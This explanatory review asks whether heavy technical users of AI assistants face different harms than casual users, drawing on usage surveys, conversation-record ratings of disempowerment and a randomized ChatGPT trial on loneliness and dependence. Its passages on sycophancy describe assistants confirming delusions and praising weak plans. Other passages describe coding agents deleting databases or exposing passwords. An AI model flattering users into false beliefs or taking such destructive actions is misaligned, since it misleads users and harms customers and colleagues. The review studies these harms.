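# Does heavy technical use of AI assistants carry different risks from casual use?

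## The question and how to sort users

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to write from an enormous body of text and that its maker has then trained to be useful in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude appear most often in the research. People use these assistants for help with letters, medical symptoms, homework and software, and for companionship. Some people use them far more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A quarter of those users had held 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had held 193 or more.

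A programmer uses an AI assistant throughout the workday to read her company's code, propose changes and run tests. A retired teacher asks the same assistant three or four questions a week, about things like a roasting time or a phrase in a letter from the bank. A wrong roasting time may spoil the teacher's dinner. The programmer may accept dozens of changes a day, read each a little less closely than the last, and slowly lose the habit of writing such code herself. But she also has an advantage over the teacher, because code that doesn't work often fails visibly.

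Do heavy technical users come to different harms from casual users, and would safety tests built around typical users reveal those harms? These questions need separate answers. Programmers might run a risk that existing tests already cover well. Or they might be no worse off on average than anyone else, while a few of them run into a harm that no test covers.

### Basic terms

Heavy use means many hours, messages or sessions. Technical use means any amount of use for programming, engineering, data or scientific work, so a chemist who asks for help with one formula a month is a light technical user. Casual use means occasional use for everyday questions and small tasks.

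Researchers count use in turns, conversations and sessions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which collected the full histories of 300 ChatGPT users, defines a turn as one prompt with its reply and a conversation as a group of turns. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat a conversation as a single session, meaning one page in the ChatGPT app. A session in this sense can span several sittings. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the average conversation had six turns and spanned 16.6 hours. A few very long conversations raise that average, but people clearly leave conversations and come back to them.

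A language model retains nothing between replies, so for each reply the software sends it the conversation so far, along with the company's instructions and any files. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. An early error therefore keeps affecting the replies until the conversation ends or the software trims the older text. With stored memory, the software also saves notes from past conversations and adds them to the context window of new ones, so a user who opens a new conversation does not start completely fresh. A test that starts with no history or notes resembles the teacher's use much more than the programmer's.

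A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and carries out programming tasks over many steps. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, limit the term to tools inside a programmer's editor or terminal that can change the code directly, which excludes chat windows on the web. Bad advice in a chat window has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can run a bad command on its own.

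Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by praising a weak business plan as brilliant. To look for such faults without recruiting people, developers run persona tests. They write a persona, a short description of an invented user ("a nurse on night shifts who has just moved to a new town"), and give it to a second model, the user simulator, which plays that person in conversation with the assistant. A human or machine grader then reads the conversation. These tests cover only the users someone thought to describe, and simulated users do not always behave like real ones.

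### What "heavy technical user" mixes together

The phrase "heavy technical use" covers how much a person uses an assistant, what they use it for, how much of the work they hand over, and the circumstances they live in, all of which vary separately.

Programmers who work with agents spend a lot of time using AI. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it, according to an Anthropic report that draws on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An hour with an agent is not quite equivalent to an hour of conversation, because the agent can keep working while its user reads email.

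How much people delegate to an AI assistant depends partly on the product. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored on average 0.37 points higher than conversations in the ordinary chat window and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when doing the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code.

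Programmers also differ in how closely they check an agent's work. Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13 were working on familiar tasks and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, stated their requirements and let the agent lead, watching its decisions and the program's output without necessarily reading the code. The fieldwork dates from autumn 2025, and developers may check less now. Still, two programmers who use an agent for the same number of hours can have very different exposure to its mistakes, and the one who knows less about the subject may also check less.

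People who use AI for the same purpose can differ in their personal circumstances. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, sorts users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and separately by what they talk about. On Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, the conversations divided into coding help and personal disclosure, so people use even a companion product for different purposes. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the support they drew from AI and sorted them into five groups. The group that drew the most practical help had an average well-being score of 3.18. The group that drew the most emotional support and companionship averaged 1.73, and people who drew little support of any kind averaged 3.60.

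Those averages cannot show that seeking comfort from a chatbot makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek it. That would be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who enters a group rather than from what the assistant does to them. Selection effects complicate findings about programmers just as much. If heavy technical users slept badly, the cause might be the hours of use, the deadlines that come with the job, the strain of repairing what an agent broke, or insomnia that led them to work at night. A daily time limit would help with only some of these causes.

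### A grid of amount and purpose

Amount and purpose of use are the easiest of these variables to observe, and combining them in a table gives a first way to sort users. The people described in the cells are invented.

| | Technical work | Everyday and office tasks | Company and emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional use | A biologist who wants help with a chart every few weeks | The retired teacher with her roasting times | A man who talks over a quarrel with his brother, twice a year |
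| Heavy use | The programmer with a coding agent open all day | A letting agent who runs every email and report through the assistant | A widower who talks to the assistant for hours each evening |

Only one of the six cells, the teacher's, is casual use. The programmer and the teacher differ in both amount and purpose of use, so a researcher who compares them can't tell which caused any difference in risk. A researcher could study the effect of amount by comparing the programmer with the biologist. The letting agent and the widower use the assistant as much as the programmer does, so they are better comparisons for studying the effect of purpose.

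The cell for heavy technical use also includes very different users. A programmer at a bank has colleagues who review her work and tests that fail when the code is wrong. Someone who spends his nights developing a new theory of gravity with a chatbot is also doing technical work by the definition above, but he may have only the chatbot to check it. Sycophancy could do him far more damage than the programmer. The grid does not separate these users, so a test plan has to record how much outside checking each user gets as well as which cell they are in.

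### Where heavy use begins

Researchers sort users by very different standards. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a public survey, counts anyone who uses a language model at least once a week as a regular user. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) recruited "high-engagement" users, with a minimum of three hours a week. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that concentrated on heavy voice users, ranked people against one another. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) coded 185 reports of harm and set by far the highest threshold.

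| Threshold | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a week (*Large Language Models in the UK*) | People with a settled habit | Any difference between one question a week and ten hours a day |
| Every day (a common survey answer) | Routine use | Length: one short question counts as much as a full day's work |
| More than three hours a week, for at least a month (Manoli and colleagues) | Sustained use | Differences at the top, where many programmers would pass the bar within a day |
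| At least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity (Karnam and colleagues) | A long record, good for tracing change | People who spend weeks inside a few huge conversations |
| Top 1,000 by voice messages on a given day (Phang and colleagues) | The extreme end of a live product | Heavy users who type |
| Top tenth by time in a 28-day trial (Phang and colleagues) | The heaviest users within one known group | Any fixed number of hours |
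| Most waking hours, or repeated sessions of eight hours or more or overnight (Morrin and colleagues) | Use that crowds out sleep and other activities | Purpose, and whether the person could stop |

Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 users by voice messages on even one day stayed in the heavy group for the rest of the study. Programmers presumably type most of their work, so a group chosen this way will contain few people who use the assistant heavily for coding.

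Whether someone falls in the top tenth of users depends on how much the others use the tool. In the trial, 981 people completed four weeks with an instruction to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in total. Most aimed for roughly that minimum, and the heaviest tenth went well beyond it. But an average Claude Code user, at 20 hours a week, passes 140 minutes on the first working day. We can't tell from the trial whether a result about its top tenth also holds for people who program all day.

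Daily use, by contrast, is too low a threshold for heavy use. Huang and colleagues note that about half of professional software developers already use AI tools every day, and all of them would count as heavy users.

The eight-hour threshold was designed for reports of crisis, where that much use is something a clinician would want to know about. In a workplace, it would also include a programmer on an ordinary shift. Morrin and colleagues partly address this by coding compulsive use separately. They define it as impaired control over use, together with either putting the chatbot ahead of other activities or continuing despite recognized harm. A programmer who uses an assistant all day and stops when work ends has intensive use but not compulsive use. Even trained raters found intensive use hard to judge from short written accounts. They agreed on 83% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.59,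 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hours may not be the best unit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who felt dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. How often they used chatbots and how their habits had changed looked like better signs of dependence than session length. Anthropic (2026), in its March Economic Index report, sorted people by how long they had been using Claude. It found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and more often got a successful response, so heavy users in their third week and those in their third year may need to be treated as different groups. A study that recorded hours, frequency, recent change and loss of control separately, rather than under a single label, would let readers set their own cutoffs.

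### One account in several cells

The grid is easier to apply to uses than to people, because the same person may use an assistant for both practical work and emotional support. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users and interviewed 30 of them, 15 who used ChatGPT and 15 who used Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. Thirteen of the ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a tool, but about a third of the 15 also confided in it or used it as a counselor. Nearly all the Replika users wanted companionship, and about half also used it for practical work such as writing or language practice. One 23-year-old engineering student complained that ChatGPT could not give accurate instructions about three-dimensional objects. He also felt isolated after moving to a new city, and talked to ChatGPT about his emotional troubles.

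Thirty volunteers cannot show how common this is, and several of the ChatGPT users resisted emotional use because they feared losing control. But studies using other methods have found the same mix of practical and emotional use. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), who used chatbots once a day, said he used them for professional code generation and for therapy or companionship. In the Chinese survey, the group that drew the most emotional support from AI also got more information and practical help from it than average. Under the coding rules in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a person who describes a chatbot as "helper, adviser, mentor" counts as both a productivity user and a social one.

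People also move between cells over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three. The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users. A human reader agreed with only about a third of the conversations their classifier labeled as expressive, so the measured level is an upper bound, and the direction of the change is more reliable. When one of the researchers read 400 of these conversations in full, nearly all included a request for information, advice or a task, usually about the personal matter the user had disclosed.

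Tests whose personas are either programmers or lonely people, but never both, leave out people like the engineering student. If stored memory is on, the assistant may also see what he wrote about his isolation when he asks about his coursework.

### Counting by job, account or conversation

How many users of each kind a researcher finds depends on what they choose to count.

Job titles are easy to collect but can be a very misleading way to sort users. In the survey for its June report, Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for other things. Computer and mathematical occupations matched much more closely, making up roughly 30% of respondents and a comparable share of usage. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the analysis left out infrequent users, but these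 limitations alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for managers. Job titles may be a fair guide to technical work in the aggregate, but they reveal little about what else a programmer does with the assistant after hours.

Companion use of ChatGPT can look normal or marginal depending on whether one counts accounts or turns. By mid-2025, according to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 70% of their participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one turn in a given month, but such turns made up only 9.1% of the average participant's total. The account figure is also more sensitive to labeling errors, because one mistaken label in a month can be enough to move a whole account into the companion group. The model that labeled the turns was right on 72% of a checked sample.

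Figures from different sources show a similar spread. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. It also cites an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations were affective, meaning that people sought emotional support, advice or company. These figures don't contradict each other, because the surveys counted people who had ever used any product in these ways, while the estimate is a share of conversations on one product.

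In Anthropic's June data, personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A tester who samples records on a Tuesday will therefore get a set of users that looks more work-focused than one who samples on a Sunday, though many of the people are surely the same.

Accounts are the right unit for estimating how many people a fault could reach, and conversations are the right unit for estimating how often it could occur. To find out whether the same person seeks both coding help and relief from loneliness from an assistant, a researcher has to link each account's conversations, which a random sample of conversations does not allow.

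### Kinds of harm

Different harms leave evidence in different places. False beliefs range from a wrong answer that a user accepts to a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user and chatbot develop a false belief together. A transcript will often show such a belief growing, but it may not show whether the user acted on it.

Dependence should be divided into two kinds, emotional and functional. Emotional dependence is feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Functional dependence is relying on a tool because it is useful and part of one's routine. The programmer who gets little done during an outage is functionally dependent, much as office workers are on email. Asking only whether users would miss the assistant cannot distinguish her dependence from the widower's emotional dependence. Loneliness should be measured before and after a period of use, because people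 who are already lonely may seek out chatbots.

Over-trust, lost skill and overwork can be hard to see in conversation records. Over-trust, which means checking a system's output less than its reliability warrants, can look like efficient work. Lost skill shows only when the person has to work without the assistant. Overwork shows in people's hours, their sleep and how many tasks they run at once, and a user may welcome it for months.

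Damage to data or systems, such as a deleted database or a password exposed in public code, happens mostly with coding agents and other tools that can act on their own. Evidence of it appears more in command logs than in what the user typed. The people harmed may be customers or colleagues who never used the assistant, so even a large survey of users would miss them.

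## Measuring harm in conversation records

Companies that run AI assistants hold records of millions of conversations, and a language model can read far more of them than any team of people could. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, dated December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was largely examining its own product.

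Transcripts usually end before the user acts, so the researchers could not observe most harm directly. They instead rated disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Reality distortion potential is high when, for example, the assistant agrees that a neighbor is spying on the user through the television. Value judgment distortion potential is high when a user repeatedly asks whether she is a good person and accepts the assistant's judgment. Action distortion potential is high when the assistant writes every message in a courtship and the user sends them unchanged.

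### How the rating worked

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first screened every conversation. It removed those that were plainly instrumental, such as debugging, data analysis and factual questions, and those in which users tried to misuse the assistant. It was instructed to keep unclear cases, and it kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each form of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, an assistant that lets a mistaken statistic pass would be rated mild, and one that confirms that a government plot exists would be rated severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions the researchers expected to make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and authority projection, which means placing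 the AI's judgment above one's own. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user's regret over a message Claude had drafted.

To understand the ratings, the researchers had Opus write a short description of the behavior in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarized each cluster. The researchers worked from these summaries without reading the raw transcripts, which protects privacy but makes errors harder to catch. During development, they noticed that some summaries did not quite match the conversations.

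To check the ratings, a human labeler scored 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the published rates combine moderate and severe, so rating a mild conversation as moderate adds it to the count. Among the conversations picked out for authority projection, the second most common pattern was the reverse of the target, with users making the AI defer to them. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise estimates. Errors of this size probably wouldn't eliminate a gap as wide as the one between relationships and software, but they might eliminate a gap between 5% and 6%.

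### What the ratings found

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives approximate rates for every level.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
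| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Opus detected them in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgments. These are probably undercounts, because the user had to reveal the effect in the same conversation. If a man sent the drafted message and regretted it but never came back to say so, his case would not be counted.

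Ratings varied widely by subject. Opus rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as moderate or severe on at least one of the three forms of potential, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure nearer 9.5%. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic.

The rate of flagged conversations also rose with each amplifying factor, meaning how vulnerable, attached, reliant or deferential the user seemed. It rose most steadily with vulnerability and reliance. Among flagged conversations, signs of actual distortion also became more common as these factors increased, most of all with attachment and deference. But part of this link comes from the rating rules. A user who says she trusts the AI's judgment over her own is rated higher for authority projection, and the same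 kind of statement is also a sign of severe value judgment distortion. In addition, one model gave all of a conversation's ratings from the same transcript, so a misreading could raise several scores at once.

Amount of use is not one of the four factors, and under the rules, Opus was not to treat long conversations or frequent use as evidence of dependence. This keeps functional dependence out of the ratings, but it also means the study does not compare heavy and light users.

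User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these ratings. In a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, flagged conversations got more thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only when users appeared to have acted against their own judgment or values. A developer who reviewed only the thumbs-down conversations would therefore miss many of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

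### Why software conversations score so low

The screen can explain only a little of the gap between the software and relationships rates. It removed purely technical conversations before the rating began but left them in the total as if they had scored zero, which could lower the software rate. When Sharma and colleagues ran the screen alongside the full ratings on 5,000 of the feedback conversations, it dropped about 12% of those that the full ratings flagged. In the December sample, Opus rated 7,200 conversations moderate or severe for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgment distortion and 13,172 for action distortion, so it flagged at most 28,255 conversations. If the screen missed the same proportion there, it lost fewer than 4,000. Even if all of those were among the roughly 600,000 software conversations, they would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the software rate. The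 miss rate may be somewhat different in ordinary traffic, which contains more technical work than the feedback set, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap.

The definition of harm greatly affects how technical conversations are rated. Under the rating rules, writing or debugging code is rated "none" for action distortion. Wrong code and wrong calculations count as task failures rather than distorted beliefs. Regret over bad technical advice does not count as a sign of actual distortion, and extensive use for coding does not count as reliance unless the user is emotionally dependent. Sharma and colleagues also exclude most loss of skill, which they compare to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They would count a lost skill only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

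If a programmer stopped checking her agent's changes and released a bug that exposed her customers' addresses, all her conversations could still score "none". These scoring choices are defensible in a study of personal autonomy, but they mean that the low rate for software doesn't measure over-trust, lost skill or damage to systems, the harms one would most expect among programmers. Anyone who reuses the researchers' published prompts to monitor a coding product will miss the same harms.

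The data also leave out most of the places where programmers work with agents, because they cover only Claude.ai chats on consumer accounts and not Claude Code sessions. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which it analyzed conversations for outside researchers. For METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it analyzed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, which came from consumer users who had opted in to data sharing. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise customers and API users, so it will have missed many people who code for an employer.

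The low rate indicates that people who bring software problems to a chat assistant seldom go on, in the same conversation, to have a delusion confirmed or hand over their life decisions. The screen's instructions put the relationship between user and AI ahead of the topic, so a debugging session in which the user wrote that he could not function without Claude should have reached the rating stage.

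Technical skill and emotional need sometimes appear in the same conversation. One cluster of severe attachment consisted of users who had built elaborate systems to preserve an AI companion's identity between sessions, with memory documents, verification routines and plans for moving it to other platforms. Sorting conversations by subject can obscure such cases. The man with a new theory of gravity would probably count as a case of reality distortion if Claude kept confirming the theory. But his conversations would presumably fall under science and technology, along with some 250,000 mostly ordinary ones that made up about 17% of the sample. A few people could be in serious trouble even though the rate for the whole subject is below 1%.

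### From conversations to people

We can't work out a person's risk from a rate per conversation without knowing how many conversations she has. Suppose a programmer has 90 technical conversations and 10 about relationships in a week, while a casual user has three, all about relationships. If 1% of technical conversations and 8% of relationship conversations are flagged, the programmer can expect 1.7 flagged conversations a week (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.08) and the casual user 0.24 (3 × 0.08).

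| Measure | Programmer | Casual user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations per week | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| Share of conversations flagged | 1.7% | 8% |
| Flagged conversations per hour, assuming 20 hours and half an hour of use | 0.085 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one in a week, if flags fall at random | 82% | 22% |
| Chance of at least one in a week, if the same few people get all the flags | 8–9% | 8% |

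The programmer has seven times as many flagged conversations per week as the casual user, but the casual user's rate is almost five times as high per conversation and more than five times as high per hour. A headline could therefore report either user as having the higher rate, depending on which measure it used.

The 1% is a ceiling, because the measured software rate was below it. At 0.1%, the programmer's total falls to 0.89, and at zero it is 0.8. She still has more than three times as many flagged conversations as the casual user, but almost all of them come from talking about relationships. If she had only three relationship conversations a week, as the casual user does, her total would be 1.14 at the 1% rate and 0.33 at 0.1%. Whether her technical work adds much risk depends on the exact software rate, which the study did not establish.

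The most important assumption, that each user runs the average risk for a subject, may not hold. The 8% for relationships includes both people who want help with an anniversary card and people who ask every night whether their partner still loves them. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters. If flags fall at random across conversations, most programmers of this kind will have at least one in any given week. But suppose that 8% of people have all their relationship conversations flagged, 1% have all their technical conversations flagged, and nobody else has any. The average rates and the expected totals of 1.7 and 0.24 stay the same, but the programmer is now hardly more likely than the casual user to have any flagged conversations. If she does have any, she will have at least ten a week.

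The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell where because they did not link conversations from the same account. Heavy users might also be more or less likely than others to belong to the unlucky group. People in distress may talk to an assistant for longer, and if the programmer is one of them, her conversations about relationships would be riskier than average. But she may instead be content and like getting a second opinion.

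The example also simplifies in smaller ways. It gives each conversation one subject, although the study's subject shares add up to well over 100%, so many conversations had several. It also treats all conversations as equal in length. The clusters of severe cases describe conversations of dozens or even hundreds of exchanges, while Karnam and colleagues found an average of six turns in ChatGPT conversations. Someone who starts a new conversation for each question may count fifty times as much as someone who continues one long conversation all week. A flag also marks only the potential for harm.

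Anthropic's earlier study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), shows how easily a sample of conversations can obscure heavy users. Its 2.9% estimate for affective conversations on Claude drew on about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample. According to the study's appendix, no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a handful of very active people did not drive the results.

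That figure cannot show that very active people were rare. If a sample takes one conversation in 50, a person who had 50 emotional conversations that fortnight will contribute one on average, and will look the same as a sampled person who had only one. Anthropic acknowledges that such users may exist, but it did not examine extreme use or delusions in that study. It also left the study of how "power users" turn to Claude for emotional support to later work.

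### Rates counted per user

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per user and per message side by side. They describe ChatGPT in October 2025.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

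The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. A single alarming conversation can be enough to count a user, while her harmless messages that week lower the share of messages. The two figures in the suicide row are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, paired the psychosis estimate with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. With that many users, the estimates work out to about 560,000 people a week showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showing signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so their counts can't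 be added together.

A weekly rate does not convert easily into a yearly one. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment each week, the share affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 7.8%, if they are different people each week. For a clinic or a regulator, the low figure would mean a small group with a lasting problem, and the high figure a much larger group with a passing one.

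Comparing OpenAI's 0.15% with the rate of 1 in 1,200 for severe attachment on Claude does not establish that ChatGPT users are more attached, because the companies used different definitions and one counted users while the other counted conversations. Their products may also attract different people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,000 conversations and found that hostility toward the assistant varied thirteenfold between models. Users already differed widely in their first message, before the model had replied, so the models' behavior was not the main cause. This kind of selection effect could also influence rates of attachment and distress.

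Counting by user is also biased against heavy users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a single flag is enough to count the person. Someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly counted that week, compared with almost 10% for someone who sends 1,000. Heavy users could therefore appear to be harmed much more often than casual users even if nobody in either group was harmed.

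False alarms on this scale can happen when the event is rare. OpenAI notes that it has to tolerate some of them to catch enough true cases, and that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. When Zeng and colleagues corrected for the precision of their detectors, a raw rate of 3.0% fell to 0.90%, which implies that about seven in ten flags were wrong. Before comparing heavy and light users, researchers should have people check a sample of flags from each group, because a programmer who writes about "killing child processes" may set off a different kind of false alarm from a sarcastic teenager.

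### Choosing what to count

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends fixing the population, the event and the period before counting anything. In one of its examples, the population is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the event is the AI encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

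The rate for this question covers a much narrower set of conversations than all traffic. If a million programmers joined the service and talked only about code, this rate would stay the same, but a rate across all traffic would fall, making the product seem safer. In the thumbs-up and thumbs-down records, the share of flagged conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025 while software's share fell. Because of that shift in subjects, some of the rise would have occurred even if nobody's conversations had changed. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate also rose within the high-risk subjects, so the shift cannot fully explain the increase. They could not separate changes in the models from changes in who uses Claude or who gives feedback.

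A rate per conversation is the right choice for judging the assistant, such as when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same kind of request. It also helps a tester estimate how many conversations they are likely to have to read to find a fault. It works best within one subject, because an average across conversations about coding and heartbreak doesn't show the rate for either.

To find out who is at risk, researchers have to count users over a stated period and record how much each one uses the assistant and for what purpose. A weekly share for the whole user base, like OpenAI's, does not show whether the people in distress are programmers, lonely evening users or both.

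Rates per hour help show whether each additional hour of use is riskier than the one before. If flagged conversations rise in proportion to hours, heavy users have more of them simply because they spend more time with the assistant. If they rise faster, long use itself may be doing harm, or people who are already in trouble may stay longer. For coding agents, the number of changes a person accepts or commands an agent runs may measure exposure better than hours do.

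Researchers could make all of these counts from conversation records if they linked each account's conversations under suitable privacy protection. Anthropic says that its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss sustained patterns, and that studying disempowerment across each user's conversations could lead to safeguards that respond to those patterns. Real-world evidence about cumulative use remains scarce, as Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users.

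## Testing whether heavy use causes loneliness and dependence

Conversation records show what users typed, but not how lonely they were a month earlier or how many friends they have seen since. To find out whether prolonged use changes people, researchers have to question the same people more than once, and preferably assign them at random to different ways of using the assistant. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a trial and published it in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Four of its 11 authors work at OpenAI, whose product the trial tested.

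### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (typing, a formal and reserved voice, or a lively voice that expressed feelings) and one of three kinds of conversation. People in the open-ended groups chose their own subjects. Those in the personal groups received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they were most grateful for. Those in the non-personal groups received daily prompts about practical matters or general knowledge, such as planning three days in Paris or explaining inflation to a child. The combinations of mode and conversation made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end.

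Only 981 people, or 39% of those enrolled, completed the trial. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the task three days in a row, sent very few messages or ignored their assigned mode, so the results describe people who could keep up a daily routine.

Participants filled in four questionnaires. The loneliness questions covered how often they felt left out or isolated. The socializing questions covered how many relatives and friends they had seen or heard from in the past week, could confide in or could call on for help. The emotional dependence questions included whether they could bear to lose access to the chatbot. The problematic use questions included lost sleep, neglected tasks and failed attempts to cut down.

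People used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The lightest user averaged about one minute and the heaviest 27.65. Fang and colleagues compared people's final scores with their average daily use, adjusting for starting scores, age, gender, mode and kind of conversation. People who spent more time had worse scores on all four outcomes. The last column of the table shows the difference in final score for each extra standard deviation (SD, a typical distance from the average) of daily time.

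| Outcome | Scale | Average at start (SD) | Difference in final score per SD of daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 (0.77) | 0.03 |
| Socializing | 0–5 | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 1.45 (0.73) | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 (0.35) | 0.04 |

The starting scores for dependence and problematic use come from the end of the first week, when people had used the chatbot long enough to answer the questions.

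These differences are small. The largest, for emotional dependence, is a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, or about a seventh of the standard deviation at the start. The link with loneliness is the least secure of the four. It was no longer statistically significant in a model that also adjusted for personality, earlier chatbot use and opinions of the chatbot, while the other three remained significant.

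A small average change can hide larger changes in a few people. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest groups showed a statistically significant drop in social contact and rise in dependence. But these people probably weren't using ChatGPT mainly for work. More of the top tenth had been assigned to the lively voice with no set subject than to any other condition. Among people who could choose their subjects, small talk also made up a larger share of conversations as total time rose.

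On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month, by about 0.02 points a week, and socialized slightly less. We can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used a chatbot. A holiday or a change of season could have affected everyone in the same way.

### Long practical conversations and dependence

People who spent longer on non-personal conversations lost less social contact than people who spent longer on open-ended ones, but they became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is the result that comes closest to answering the question about technical users.

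Fang and colleagues found this with interaction terms, which measure how much the link between two things differs from one group to another. In the open-ended groups, each standard deviation of extra daily time went with a socializing score 0.079 points lower. The interaction term for non-personal conversation was 0.052, so the drop in those groups was only 0.027 points (−0.079 + 0.052). Emotional dependence also rose with daily time in the open-ended groups, but it rose more steeply in the non-personal groups, by about 0.05 points more per standard deviation. If the groups really had the same slope, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about six trials out of 1,000 (p = 0.006).

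The pattern would fit a programmer who sees her friends as usual but struggles to get through a day without her AI assistant. Still, the pattern is weak evidence about programmers.

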